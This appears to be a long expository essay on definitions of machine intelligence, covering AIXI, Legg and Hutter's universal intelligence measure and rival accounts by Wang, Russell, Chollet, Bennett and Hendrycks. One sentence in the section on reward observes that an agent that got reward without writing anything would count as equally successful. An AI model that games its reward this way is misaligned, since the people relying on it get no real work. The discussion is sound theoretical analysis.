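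An invented example shows why the alternation matters. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a 40% probability to the first case. With one press left, A is better because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for B. With two presses left and equally weighted rewards, pressing A twice earns 1.0. Pressing B first leads to a total of 2 if B gives rewards, and if it doesn't, the agent can switch to A and earn 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent should try B first. AIXI explores in this way without a separate instruction to be curious, because its rule accounts for how it could use the information.

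### How well AIXI learns

Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in at least one. Legg explains that this is a weaker guarantee than it seems, since many agents may share this property and all of them might typically perform poorly. A stronger theorem for narrower classes of environments states that if some agent can learn to perform optimally in the long run in every environment in a class, then a version of AIXI restricted to that class can too.

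In some environments no agent can do this. Legg describes one of Hutter's examples, in which an agent must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward and the other to none, and the agent can't go back, so it learns which door was right too late to use the knowledge. An agent that knew the answer in advance would choose correctly, but it would fail if someone swapped the doors.

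Learning can also be very slow. Suppose that only one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward. Ten bits are enough to identify it, but an agent with no clues will press about 500 wrong buttons on average before finding it. By comparison, the total error in predicting a sequence with a 10-bit program would be at most about 7. The number of mistakes can grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment, even for AIXI.

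*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". The textbook also covers approximations that consider a manageable class of environments and sample some of the possible futures. Hutter's slides report that one such program learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker from scratch. This shows that the theory can be useful to programmers, though these games are far simpler than the range of environments AIXI was designed for.

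### What the theory takes for granted

Anyone who accepts AIXI as a model of ideal intelligence also accepts several assumptions that the mathematics doesn't prove. One is that the world is computable, apart from any truly random events. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every physical system we know of meets this condition. Even if the world isn't computable, M still predicts it well as long as some computable predictor does. A more awkward difficulty for AIXI is that it isn't computable itself, so the environments in its mixture don't include a world that contains another AIXI.

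The theory also treats every goal as collecting reward. Legg thinks that, with a little imagination, this covers playing chess, landing an aeroplane and writing an award-winning novel. A checkmate or a safe landing is easy to reward, but for a novel someone has to decide how much reward each page deserves, and the theory includes no method for doing so. If the agent found a way to get the reward without writing anything, it would be just as successful by the theory's standard.

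AIXI, like Russell and Norvig's ideal agent, is rational because it maximizes expected success. An agent that opens the wrong door has still acted rationally if it had no way of knowing better. How the agent thinks doesn't matter. Legg describes AIXI's method as in effect a brute-force search through all possible futures, which is nothing like how people think. Someone who believes that intelligence requires insight, and that such a search has none, will not accept AIXI as the ideal.

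Finally, the theory doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. Legg defines an agent by the probabilities of its possible next actions, given any history, so both a computer program and a person pushing buttons can be agents. Consciousness and the amount of computation matter only if they change what the agent does, which is why AIXI can search every future without penalty. Two agents that always act alike therefore score the same on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ, even if one runs on a phone and the other needs a warehouse full of computers.

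## Universal intelligence as a formal definition

AIXI is a model of a perfect agent, but everything people call intelligent is imperfect. To rank real agents, Legg and Hutter needed a scale that could measure imperfect ones. They called this scale universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon). They argue for it step by step, starting from what psychologists mean by "intelligence", so readers who disagree with the result can look for the faulty step.

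### From ten definitions to one sentence

The argument starts with ten definitions, most of them by psychologists. In 1905, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon described the core of intelligence as judgement, which included the ability to adapt to circumstances. Walter Bingham called intelligence the ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, whose IQ tests are still widely used, described it as acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, which might mean good grades for one person and a career in basketball for another.

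In these ten definitions, Legg finds the features that recur across the larger collection: an environment, success at some goal, and adaptation. The emphasis on adapting implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment beforehand. He combines these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The definition names no particular mental abilities, unlike Linda Gottfredson's, which lists reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg regards intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent that couldn't plan would succeed in fewer environments, so the definition covers planning without mentioning it. It also allows for abilities that people don't have, which is useful if the agent is a machine.

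Legg says he chose the ten definitions because they take a similar perspective, so their agreement is not evidence that psychologists in general agree. He discusses others separately, including Lewis Terman's "abstract thinking", which involves neither a goal nor an environment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still rates this approach among the closest to a consensus, though the survey by Højer and colleagues suggests less agreement about goals.

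Legg and Hutter also had the equation before they had this argument for it. Υ derives from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. Legg saw that AIXI maximising the formula by construction was not enough reason to call it a measure of intelligence, so he worked towards it from the experts' definitions. Justifying a result afterwards is legitimate, but he already knew which formula the argument had to reach when he chose the ten definitions.

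### From the sentence to an equation

The agent, π, and the environment, μ, are the same as in the theory of AIXI. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward. The phrases "ability to achieve" and "a wide range" still need to be made precise.

Achievement is total reward, so someone again has to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed rate. In Legg and Hutter's example, the rate is 0.95 per step, so a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. An agent using this rate in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. But whatever the rate, some task will require planning further ahead. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

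They therefore dropped discounting and instead required that no environment give more than 1 in total reward. Some environments give most of this early, which favours quick agents, and others give it late, which favours patient ones. Legg concedes that the real world has no such limit and doesn't give rewards at all. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that assigned rewards based on the state of the world.

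The "wide range" in the definition covers every environment of this kind whose probabilities a program can compute. This includes games of chance, since a program can compute the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. A larger collection would include environments that have no finite description. Nobody could test an agent in those, and most would contain no pattern to learn.

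The collection is infinite, so a plain average is impossible. Legg and Hutter reuse AIXI's weights, 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ

| Part of the equation | What it stands for | Phrase in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The agent's score | "Intelligence measures" |
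| π | The agent | "an agent's" |
| V(π, μ) | Its expected total reward in μ, from 0 to 1 | "ability to achieve goals" |
| Σ over all μ | Every computable environment that pays out at most 1 | "in a wide range of environments" |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, halved by every extra bit | None |

Nothing in the informal sentence corresponds to the weights. None of the ten experts wrote that success in simple environments should count for more than success in complicated ones. Someone could therefore accept the sentence but reject the equation. The weights also have a large effect on the scores.

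### Deep Blue and the constant sequence

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. The first two contain simple patterns, and the third is chess. (A real chess environment would need far more than 10 bits, because its program has to contain the rules and an opponent.) One agent is a chess specialist that earns no reward elsewhere. The other is a simple learner that does well with the easiest pattern, poorly with the next one and very badly at chess.

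| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 bits (chess) | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Υ** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.231** |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.231, which is more than 200 times the specialist's score of 1/1,024. The specialist can't catch up by playing better chess because it already plays perfectly, but earning just 0.004 in the simplest environment would double its score.

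Legg similarly finds that a hypothetical program that can learn to predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111… has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that such cases arise only with artificial constructions like chess machines, since any person who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of zeros.

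This defence is odd for a measure designed for machines. A better one is that Υ was meant to reward generality, which Deep Blue almost entirely lacks, but an agent that can predict only two constant sequences also has almost no generality and still benefits from the large weights that Υ gives to simple environments. In the three-environment example, an agent that mastered only the simplest environment would score 0.25 out of a possible 0.28.

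*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this a general objection. The objection is that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. The claim about scores may be too strong. Each complex environment has a tiny weight, but the number of environments can grow with complexity nearly as fast as the weights shrink, so together they may still matter. But no single complex achievement can add much to an agent's score, however impressive it is.

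Legg concluded that, by the standard of universal intelligence, AI had gone backwards. Early AI researchers worked on programs for simple reasoning and pattern matching, which were weak but fairly general. These were hard to improve, so the field turned to narrow systems that solved specific problems well.

He did not calculate Υ for any of these programs, so the verdict follows from how the weights work, not from a measured decline. It also applies to the field as it was in 2008. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes today's leading models as solving more and more cognitive tasks that used to be reserved for humans.

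### From random actions to AIXI

Legg ranks a series of agents to show that Υ usually matches common sense. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. It still gets some reward, because some environments reward any action, but it can't exploit even an obvious pattern.

Only agents that try to fail would score lower. An agent that avoided reward as skilfully as AIXI seeks it would come last, although it would need the same ability to predict and plan. Legg considers a milder case, a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. He replies that calling someone intelligent means they would show it under some reasonable arrangement, which for this child might include a bribe. That is sensible, but the equation makes no such allowance and scores every agent as if it wanted the reward.

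One agent that ranks above the random agent keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. When it sees something familiar, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Legg argues that it does better because almost every environment has some structure it can use.

This agent's limits are clear in a game with two actions, up and down. At step *k* the agent earns 2^(−*k*) if its action differs from the previous one, and nothing if it repeats the action. The best strategy is to alternate, but the agent can't discover this because its table doesn't record the previous action. A third agent can discover the strategy because it records the last two actions, observations and rewards.

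The alternation game also reveals a gap in the argument for the second agent. A random agent changes its action half the time, so on average it gets half the available reward. If the second agent's table holds simple averages, the agent usually comes to favour the first action that is rewarded, because later rewards are much smaller. From then on it changes its action less than a tenth of the time and gets less reward than the random agent. This one game doesn't overturn the ranking, but an agent can do better in almost all environments and still have a lower Υ, because a few simple environments can outweigh the rest. Legg's rankings are plausible, but his arguments for them are informal.

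His next example is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest and earn 2^(−*k*−4), or climb and earn nothing. From the top it always slides down at the next step and earns 2^(−*k*). An agent that considers only the next reward will rest. Resting forever earns 1/16 in total, while repeatedly climbing and sliding earns 1/3. The agents described so far all choose to rest, except when a random action sends them up the slide. A fourth agent adds up its estimates of the next two rewards and finds that climbing earns more.

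One can continue in this way with longer memories and longer plans, though Legg says it soon becomes difficult to tell which of two complicated agents has the higher Υ. The maximum is certain, because a version of AIXI without discounting maximises Υ by construction. Genewein and colleagues still describe machine intelligence as a continuum with universal AI as its endpoint, and use it to discuss what might lie beyond human-level systems.

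Legg could not say how high people would score on Υ. He expected them to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for the kind of information that comes from human senses, and most computable environments provide nothing like it. He suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Legg and Hutter added that if someone proved an upper limit on Υ for feasible machines and people exceeded it, this would show that some part of human thinking is not computable.

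### Why simple environments count for more

Some unequal weighting is necessary for more than mathematical convenience. Bruce Edmonds argued that a universal measure of intelligence is impossible because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no method is best for every problem. Legg replies that these theorems assume all problems are equally likely, whereas Υ weights them unequally. This is a good reply, but it would also work for many other sets of weights.

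Legg favours simple environments because of Occam's razor. Preferring simpler hypotheses is widely considered intelligent, and IQ tests already reward it. In Raven's progressive matrices, for example, the test-taker sees a short series of abstract figures and chooses the one that comes next. Several rules might fit the series, but the correct answer follows from the simplest rule.

An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In one of Legg's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the 13th note any sensible player will say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg maintains that yes was still the intelligent answer. His measure supports this because it gives more weight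 to simpler environments, and the game is simpler when its program doesn't have to specify the trap.

A complex environment need not be difficult. Legg describes one with a rich structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. He calls a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Many people would expect a measure of intelligence to give more weight to harder problems, and Gottfredson called g, the general factor in test scores, the ability to deal with cognitive complexity. Legg instead bases the weights on the complexity of the environment, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment and not to solutions. He adds that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution may have some merit.

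*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's work a conscientious effort but rejects their use of Occam's razor. One reason to doubt that use is that advice for taking a test is not automatically a rule for scoring it. A detective should try the simple explanation first, but we don't usually judge detectives mainly by their simplest cases.

Legg can reply that a test made up mostly of complicated environments would penalize agents for expecting simplicity, even though good reasoners expect it. This is persuasive if the aim is to measure how well agents learn from scratch, but less so if the aim is to measure how well they cope with the real world, where many problems worth solving are complicated.

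### A definition nobody can calculate

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Legg compares this with the definition of randomness that the mathematician Per Martin-Löf published in 1966. Roughly, an infinite sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if it has no significant regularity or, equivalently, if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. Statisticians check for many, but a sequence that passes may still contain a pattern they missed.

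Legg argues that it would be a mistake to solve this problem by defining randomness as passing some fixed set of tests. Someone could then construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about IQ. A program with separate routines for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might earn a respectable score but be next to useless for anything else. They conclude that researchers should define the ideal as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it.

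*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure's major downside as the inability to use it directly on real agents, but still treats it as the target to approximate. This is a good reason to think that a definition of intelligence doesn't also have to be a practical test.

However, the comparison with randomness doesn't show that Υ is the right ideal. Mathematicians have more reason to trust Martin-Löf's definition because two quite different criteria, having no detectable regularity and being impossible to compress, define the same sequences. Υ has no comparable support. Its link with AIXI doesn't count as such support because Hutter built the original ranking around AIXI.

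Critics can therefore still say that Legg and Hutter have changed the meaning of the word. Legg answers that technical definitions often change a word's everyday meaning. People say they are full of energy on a spring morning, but physicists don't revise their concept of energy to match. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different measure and faces the same objection. It replies that even if intelligence isn't a natural kind, this measure is still a real physical quantity that helps explain things.

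The physicists' definition of energy is justified because energy is conserved and appears in laws that make accurate predictions. If Υ were as useful in a successful science of agents, few people would mind that it departed from ordinary usage, but so far it has helped mainly in reasoning about idealised agents. Legg also warns that everyday intuitions are a poor guide, yet he repeatedly cites them as support when Υ ranks agents as expected. If those intuitions count in favour of the measure, they should also count against it when it ranks Deep Blue below a predictor of constant sequences.

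### The Chinese room and the look-up table

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to any definition based only on behaviour. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book in English. His answers are perfect, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise produce the right output without understanding it.

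Legg replies that if understanding affects performance, Υ partly measures it, because Υ covers performance in every well-defined situation. If understanding doesn't affect performance, it has no practical consequences, and Legg isn't sure how one would define it. He says the same about emotion and free will.

Searle's defenders can accept all of this and still say that Legg has changed the subject. Legg states that his aim is to build powerful and flexible machines, and a property with no effects is irrelevant to that aim. But the property could still be part of intelligence. Legg began his thesis by complaining that AI researchers rarely ask what intelligence is, yet he bases his answer here on what they need. His reply is most convincing to those who already think that intelligence is a matter of what an agent can do, as most of his ten definitions suggest.

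Block's 1981 objection is harder to answer because it doesn't rely on the elusive concept of understanding. He imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up each reply in an enormous table prepared in advance. The table would be too large to build, but it is logically possible, and hardly anyone would call the machine intelligent. Legg accepts that such a machine could count as intelligent under his own measure. He doesn't care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

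A finite table can do well in infinitely many environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a lemma for the version of the theory with discounting and finite sets of actions and observations. If two agents act alike for the first *k* steps, their scores differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after step *k*. With a discount factor of 0.95, this share is below 1% after 90 steps.

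A table that copied an agent's first 90 actions for every possible history would therefore score within 0.01 of the agent on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two possible observations at each step, the table would need more than 10^27 entries. In Legg's version, where total rewards can't exceed 1, a long enough table can also get arbitrarily close to the agent's score. Some finite table would score almost as high as AIXI, although there is no general method for compiling it.

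Block's supporters can combine this result with Legg and Hutter's own starting point. The ten definitions stressed learning and adaptation because an intelligent individual has to cope with what it couldn't anticipate. The table never has to do this, because its compiler has already listed every history and chosen a response. One could reasonably say that the compiler is intelligent and the table only stores the results, much like the library that Legg and Hutter used against an older definition. Legg and Hutter also can't dismiss the table as impractical, because they insist that a definition should describe the ideal even when nobody can apply it.

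Legg's best response is probably that this objection treats the origin of a behaviour as part of the behaviour. Evolution also prepared people for many things, and we don't call a person less intelligent for having inherited a useful instinct. But we don't usually cite instincts as examples of intelligence either, so this response only partly answers the objection.

Ricardo Gudwin defines intelligence in much the same terms as Legg and Hutter, but thinks that judging it also requires examining the system's architecture. David Dowe proposed that a machine taking the Turing test should also need a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out the table. A similar condition on Υ would presumably not exclude AIXI, whose rule can be written in one line. However, two agents that always behaved alike could then differ in intelligence, and nobody could score an animal or an unfamiliar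 machine without first learning how it worked.

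## Other definitions offered in its place

Several researchers agree with Legg and Hutter that AI needs a definition of intelligence but think that Υ measures the wrong thing. Most of them object that the equation leaves something out, such as how much computation the agent uses or what it knew before it started. Others object that the equation treats the agent as separate from the world it acts in, or prefer to define AGI by human abilities.

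### Thinking with too little time and knowledge

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defends a definition he first published in 1995 in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019): intelligence is a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang means three things by this insufficiency. The system is finite, so it has to ration its processing time and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, with no restrictions on what it may have to learn or do.

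Someone who has a weekend to find a flat in an unfamiliar city works under these conditions, because no procedure guarantees the best flat and there is no time to see them all. A program that sorts names alphabetically does not, because it has a procedure that always succeeds and enough time to finish it. Wang calls what the program does computation, not intelligence.

Wang counts a reasonable attempt to adapt as adaptation even if it fails. A farmer who plants according to thirty years of weather and loses the crop to a freak frost has still adapted, because the choice made sense given past experience. Adaptation must also happen within the system's own lifetime, so evolution doesn't count. Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be a fixed ability, like an instinct, though he accepts that such an ability often works better in a stable environment.

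Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that defines intelligence as rationality, prefers a standard called bounded optimality because perfect rationality can take too much computation. Bounded optimality requires only the best program that a given machine can run.

The best program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose a taxi company's computer can either search every route, which takes 15 minutes and saves 10 minutes of driving, or use a rough method that takes one minute and saves 8. The rough method is better, because it gains 7 minutes overall while the full search loses 5. On a computer thirty times faster, the full search is better, because it takes half a minute and gains 9.5 minutes, compared with just under 8 for the rough method.

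A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. This makes bounded optimality attainable in principle, unlike perfect rationality. But it doesn't measure intelligence, since a thermostat with the best program its chip can hold is also bounded optimal. Wang objects that Russell's approach still selects one program from a given set. NARS, the reasoning system Wang has built around his own definition, instead has to assemble a new procedure for each problem under time pressure it can't predict.

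Legg and Hutter had already rejected this approach in 2007, calling the addition of resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible agent has limited resources, mentioning the limits adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that machines built with it were not intelligent. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They want AI to be efficient, but treat efficiency as a separate goal.

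Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. He adds that people don't usually think it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

Wang asks only whether a system can cope when its resources fall short. Both the rat and the person can, so the rat is not a good objection to his definition, though it would count against a measure that divided success by brain size. The imaginary computer is a stronger objection. If it had enough knowledge and time for every task, it would never need to adapt, so Wang would have to call it unintelligent however well it performed.

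Legg and Hutter's claim that the limits are superfluous has a weakness too. In their model, the environment waits for the agent's next action, however long that takes. Real agents all have limited time, but Υ doesn't penalise an agent for being slow. Mentioning the limit would be superfluous only if the model's environment kept changing while the agent was thinking.

Wang also objects to the assumption that the environment is a computable probability distribution. He wrongly takes this to mean that the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. The probabilities can depend on everything the agent has done. In Legg and Hutter's playground example, climbing the slide changes what happens next, and only the rules stay fixed. Wang is more convincing when he warns against confusing a computable description of the world, such as a physical theory, with the world itself.

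### The 2020 replies to Wang

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which had published Wang's paper, printed a special issue of commentaries on it in 2020. Hammer and Lofthouse (2021) report in *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* that 110 AI experts were invited to take part in the review process, and that Wang's definition won the most agreement in a related survey of 567 participants. Some respondents rejected the condition about resources or the requirement to adapt in real time. Hammer and Lofthouse develop NARS themselves, so they had an interest in presenting the definition as a success.

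Several commentators wanted to change Wang's definition. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin suggested giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

Their suggestion addresses a real difficulty. Two apprentices might both change their methods after every mistake, but only one might become good at the job. Both are adapting in Wang's sense, yet most people would call the successful one more intelligent. Wang can reply that intelligence comes in degrees and that one system may adapt more efficiently than another. But it is hard to define efficient adaptation without mentioning how well the system ends up performing.

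In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, returned to an older definition centred on achieving goals. Wang's one-sentence definition doesn't mention goals. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, kept Wang's definition but added words suggesting that an intelligent system should have some discretion over how it adapts.

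Other replies focused more on the field of AI than on intelligence. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that Wang had promised to define AI but had defined only intelligence. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, wanted a definition that covered more kinds of research. Wang could accept both points and keep his definition, because he had already acknowledged that people use the name "AI" for several fields with different goals.

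### How quickly a system learns

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, separates skill from intelligence. Let S(*t*) be a system's score on a set of problems at time *t*. Wang calls S(*t*) skill and says intelligence is closer to S′(*t*), the rate at which the score rises with experience. On this view, a program that scores 90 today and 90 next year has a lot of skill but no intelligence, while one that climbs from 20 to 50 over the same year has less skill but more intelligence.

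He thinks this is what IQ tests measure too. Stern's original IQ, the ratio of mental age to actual age, is something like an average rate of growth. Psychologists can infer the rate from one test because people start life with roughly similar abilities, so a child who is ahead at ten has probably learned faster. This inference fails for computers because a programmer may have installed the skill before the test.

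In *On the measure of intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, had used the same distinction to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The Next Web (2020) illustrated his concern with OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which needed 45,000 years' worth of play to reach a professional level. The program's level of play is impressive, but the amount it learned from each game is much less so.

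Chollet's formula has three main ingredients. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that does not follow from the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. In words, the formula is:

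intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks and ways of training, of value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose three programs reach the same standard at a new card game, where the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 and, for simplicity, the value of the skill is 1.

| Program | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.0 |
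| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

The programs play equally well, but A scores twice as high as B because it needed less practice. C needed the least practice but scores no higher than B, because its programmers had supplied most of what it needed. A program with the whole solution built in would have priors of 1 and experience of 0, so it would score 0.4, lower than the other three. That still seems too high for a program that has learned nothing.

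Legg and Hutter can correctly reply that Υ already rewards fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime. But Υ doesn't take into account where an agent's knowledge came from. If one agent knows an environment's rules from the start and another works them out in ten steps, Υ gives the first agent at least as high a score in that environment, while Chollet's measure may give the second a much higher score. His measure therefore reflects more of Ned Block's concern about a machine that looks up every answer in a table.

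Chollet's definition is also harder to apply than the small example suggests. Like Υ, it relies on program lengths that nobody can calculate in general, and nobody knows how many bits of relevant knowledge a person is born with. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), avoids the second problem by basing its puzzles on a fixed, stated set of basic concepts, which he chose to be as close as possible to those people are born with. Wang sees an overlap between Chollet's definition and his own, but considers ARC too specific to vision to be a suitable test for NARS.

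### An agent inside its world

Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, argues in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) that Chollet's measure has the same fault as the one it was meant to improve on. Both treat intelligence as a property of software, although software can't do anything by itself. In his account, hardware *f*₂ turns a program *f*₁ into behaviour, and the environment *f*₃ determines whether that behaviour succeeds. Success is therefore *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so changing the hardware or the environment can change the result even if the program stays the same.

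A robot vacuum cleaner may have a program that steers it away from the stairs. If someone swaps the wires to its left and right motors, the same program may steer it over the edge. Bennett concludes that it makes no sense to call the program intelligent on its own. He calls this mistake computational dualism, after René Descartes, who thought the pineal gland connected the mind to the body. In Bennett's account, AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

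Legg and Hutter have a partial defence. In their theory, the agent can be the whole robot, including its motors, so swapping the wires produces a different agent with a different score. If the agent is only the program, Υ still includes environments with the wires either way round. But Bennett is right that the choice of reference machine affects the score, because it determines how much weight each environment gets.

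Treating the whole robot as the agent doesn't solve every problem, because AIXI is still separate from its environment. Its rule treats its actions as free choices rather than events the world produces. AIXI can learn that a certain action leads to no further reward, but none of the environments it considers contains the machine doing its calculations. It therefore can't represent the possibility that a fall will break that machine or that someone will edit its memory, and it would expect to go on choosing actions after such a fall.

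Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a repair in 2012, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In their measure, the environment runs the agent's program and can also change it. A program that thinks for too long misses its opportunity because the environment changes in the meantime. If something damages the program, its score depends on what the damaged version achieves. Orseau and Ring describe their measure as merging Legg's measure with Russell's bounded optimality, and it answers the complaint that Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses. But if the environment replaces the program with a completely different one after the first step, it is no longer clear whose intelligence the score measures.

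Hutter has since worked on the problem himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Cole Wyeth tried to state precisely several failures often attributed to AIXI and prove that they occur. They focused on a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations.

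Self-prediction matters most when other agents are similar to the one doing the predicting. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its partner's move as independent of its own will defect, since that earns more whatever the partner does. An embedded agent may notice that its partner runs the same program and will probably make the same move. If the probability of a match is *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, about 71%. Meulemans and colleagues show that self-prediction can lead to kinds of cooperation that agents separate from their environments cannot achieve.

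These agents are still ideal and start from Solomonoff's prior, so we learn little from the theory about thinking with limited resources. It improves the account of what a perfect agent would know about itself, but Wang would have the same objection to it as to AIXI.

Bennett prefers Wang's definition to Legg and Hutter's because it makes it possible to avoid dualism. His own version describes the software, body and environment together. System A is more adaptable than system B if it can complete every task that B can and some others as well. On its own, this rule leaves many pairs unranked. Deep Blue could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but Kasparov could do many things that Deep Blue couldn't, so neither would be more adaptable than the other. Legg and Hutter's weights do rank such pairs, though the ranking is sometimes strange.

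### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors avoid most of these theoretical problems by using people as the standard. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this precise, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. They chose ten broad abilities, broke them down into narrower ones and adapted tests made for people. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, so a system that reaches the human standard in all ten scores 100.

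| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the totals don't describe the current state of AI. The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from its experience as a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap, for example by giving a model so much text at once that it seems to remember.

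The total can also hide gaps, because adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. They weighted the abilities equally to encourage breadth, but the psychological theory doesn't require equal weights.

The main objection is that these ten abilities come from research on people, who are not built to pass tests, as machines can be. Legg and Hutter gave their warning about machines with special routines for IQ problems in response to an earlier proposal, which would have counted a system as intelligent if it did well on all established intelligence tests. They argued that adding more tests only brings back the question of which ones to include. Wang would add that nine of the ten scores mostly show what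 a system can already do.

Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that they set out to define human-level AI, not intelligence in general, so a human standard is appropriate. They also describe kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder to prepare a system for the exact test. Their method is also more practical than Υ, since anyone can apply it to an existing model and see where the model falls short. But we can't use it to judge whether an octopus is more intelligent than a crow, or to compare two machines that both score 100.

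### Where the rivals really disagree

Some of these disputes are mostly about words. Wang, like Legg and Hutter, values systems that make good use of limited resources, but he includes this in intelligence, while they call it efficiency. Chollet could accept the full marks that Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 for mathematics, but he would call this a skill and ask how much training it took.

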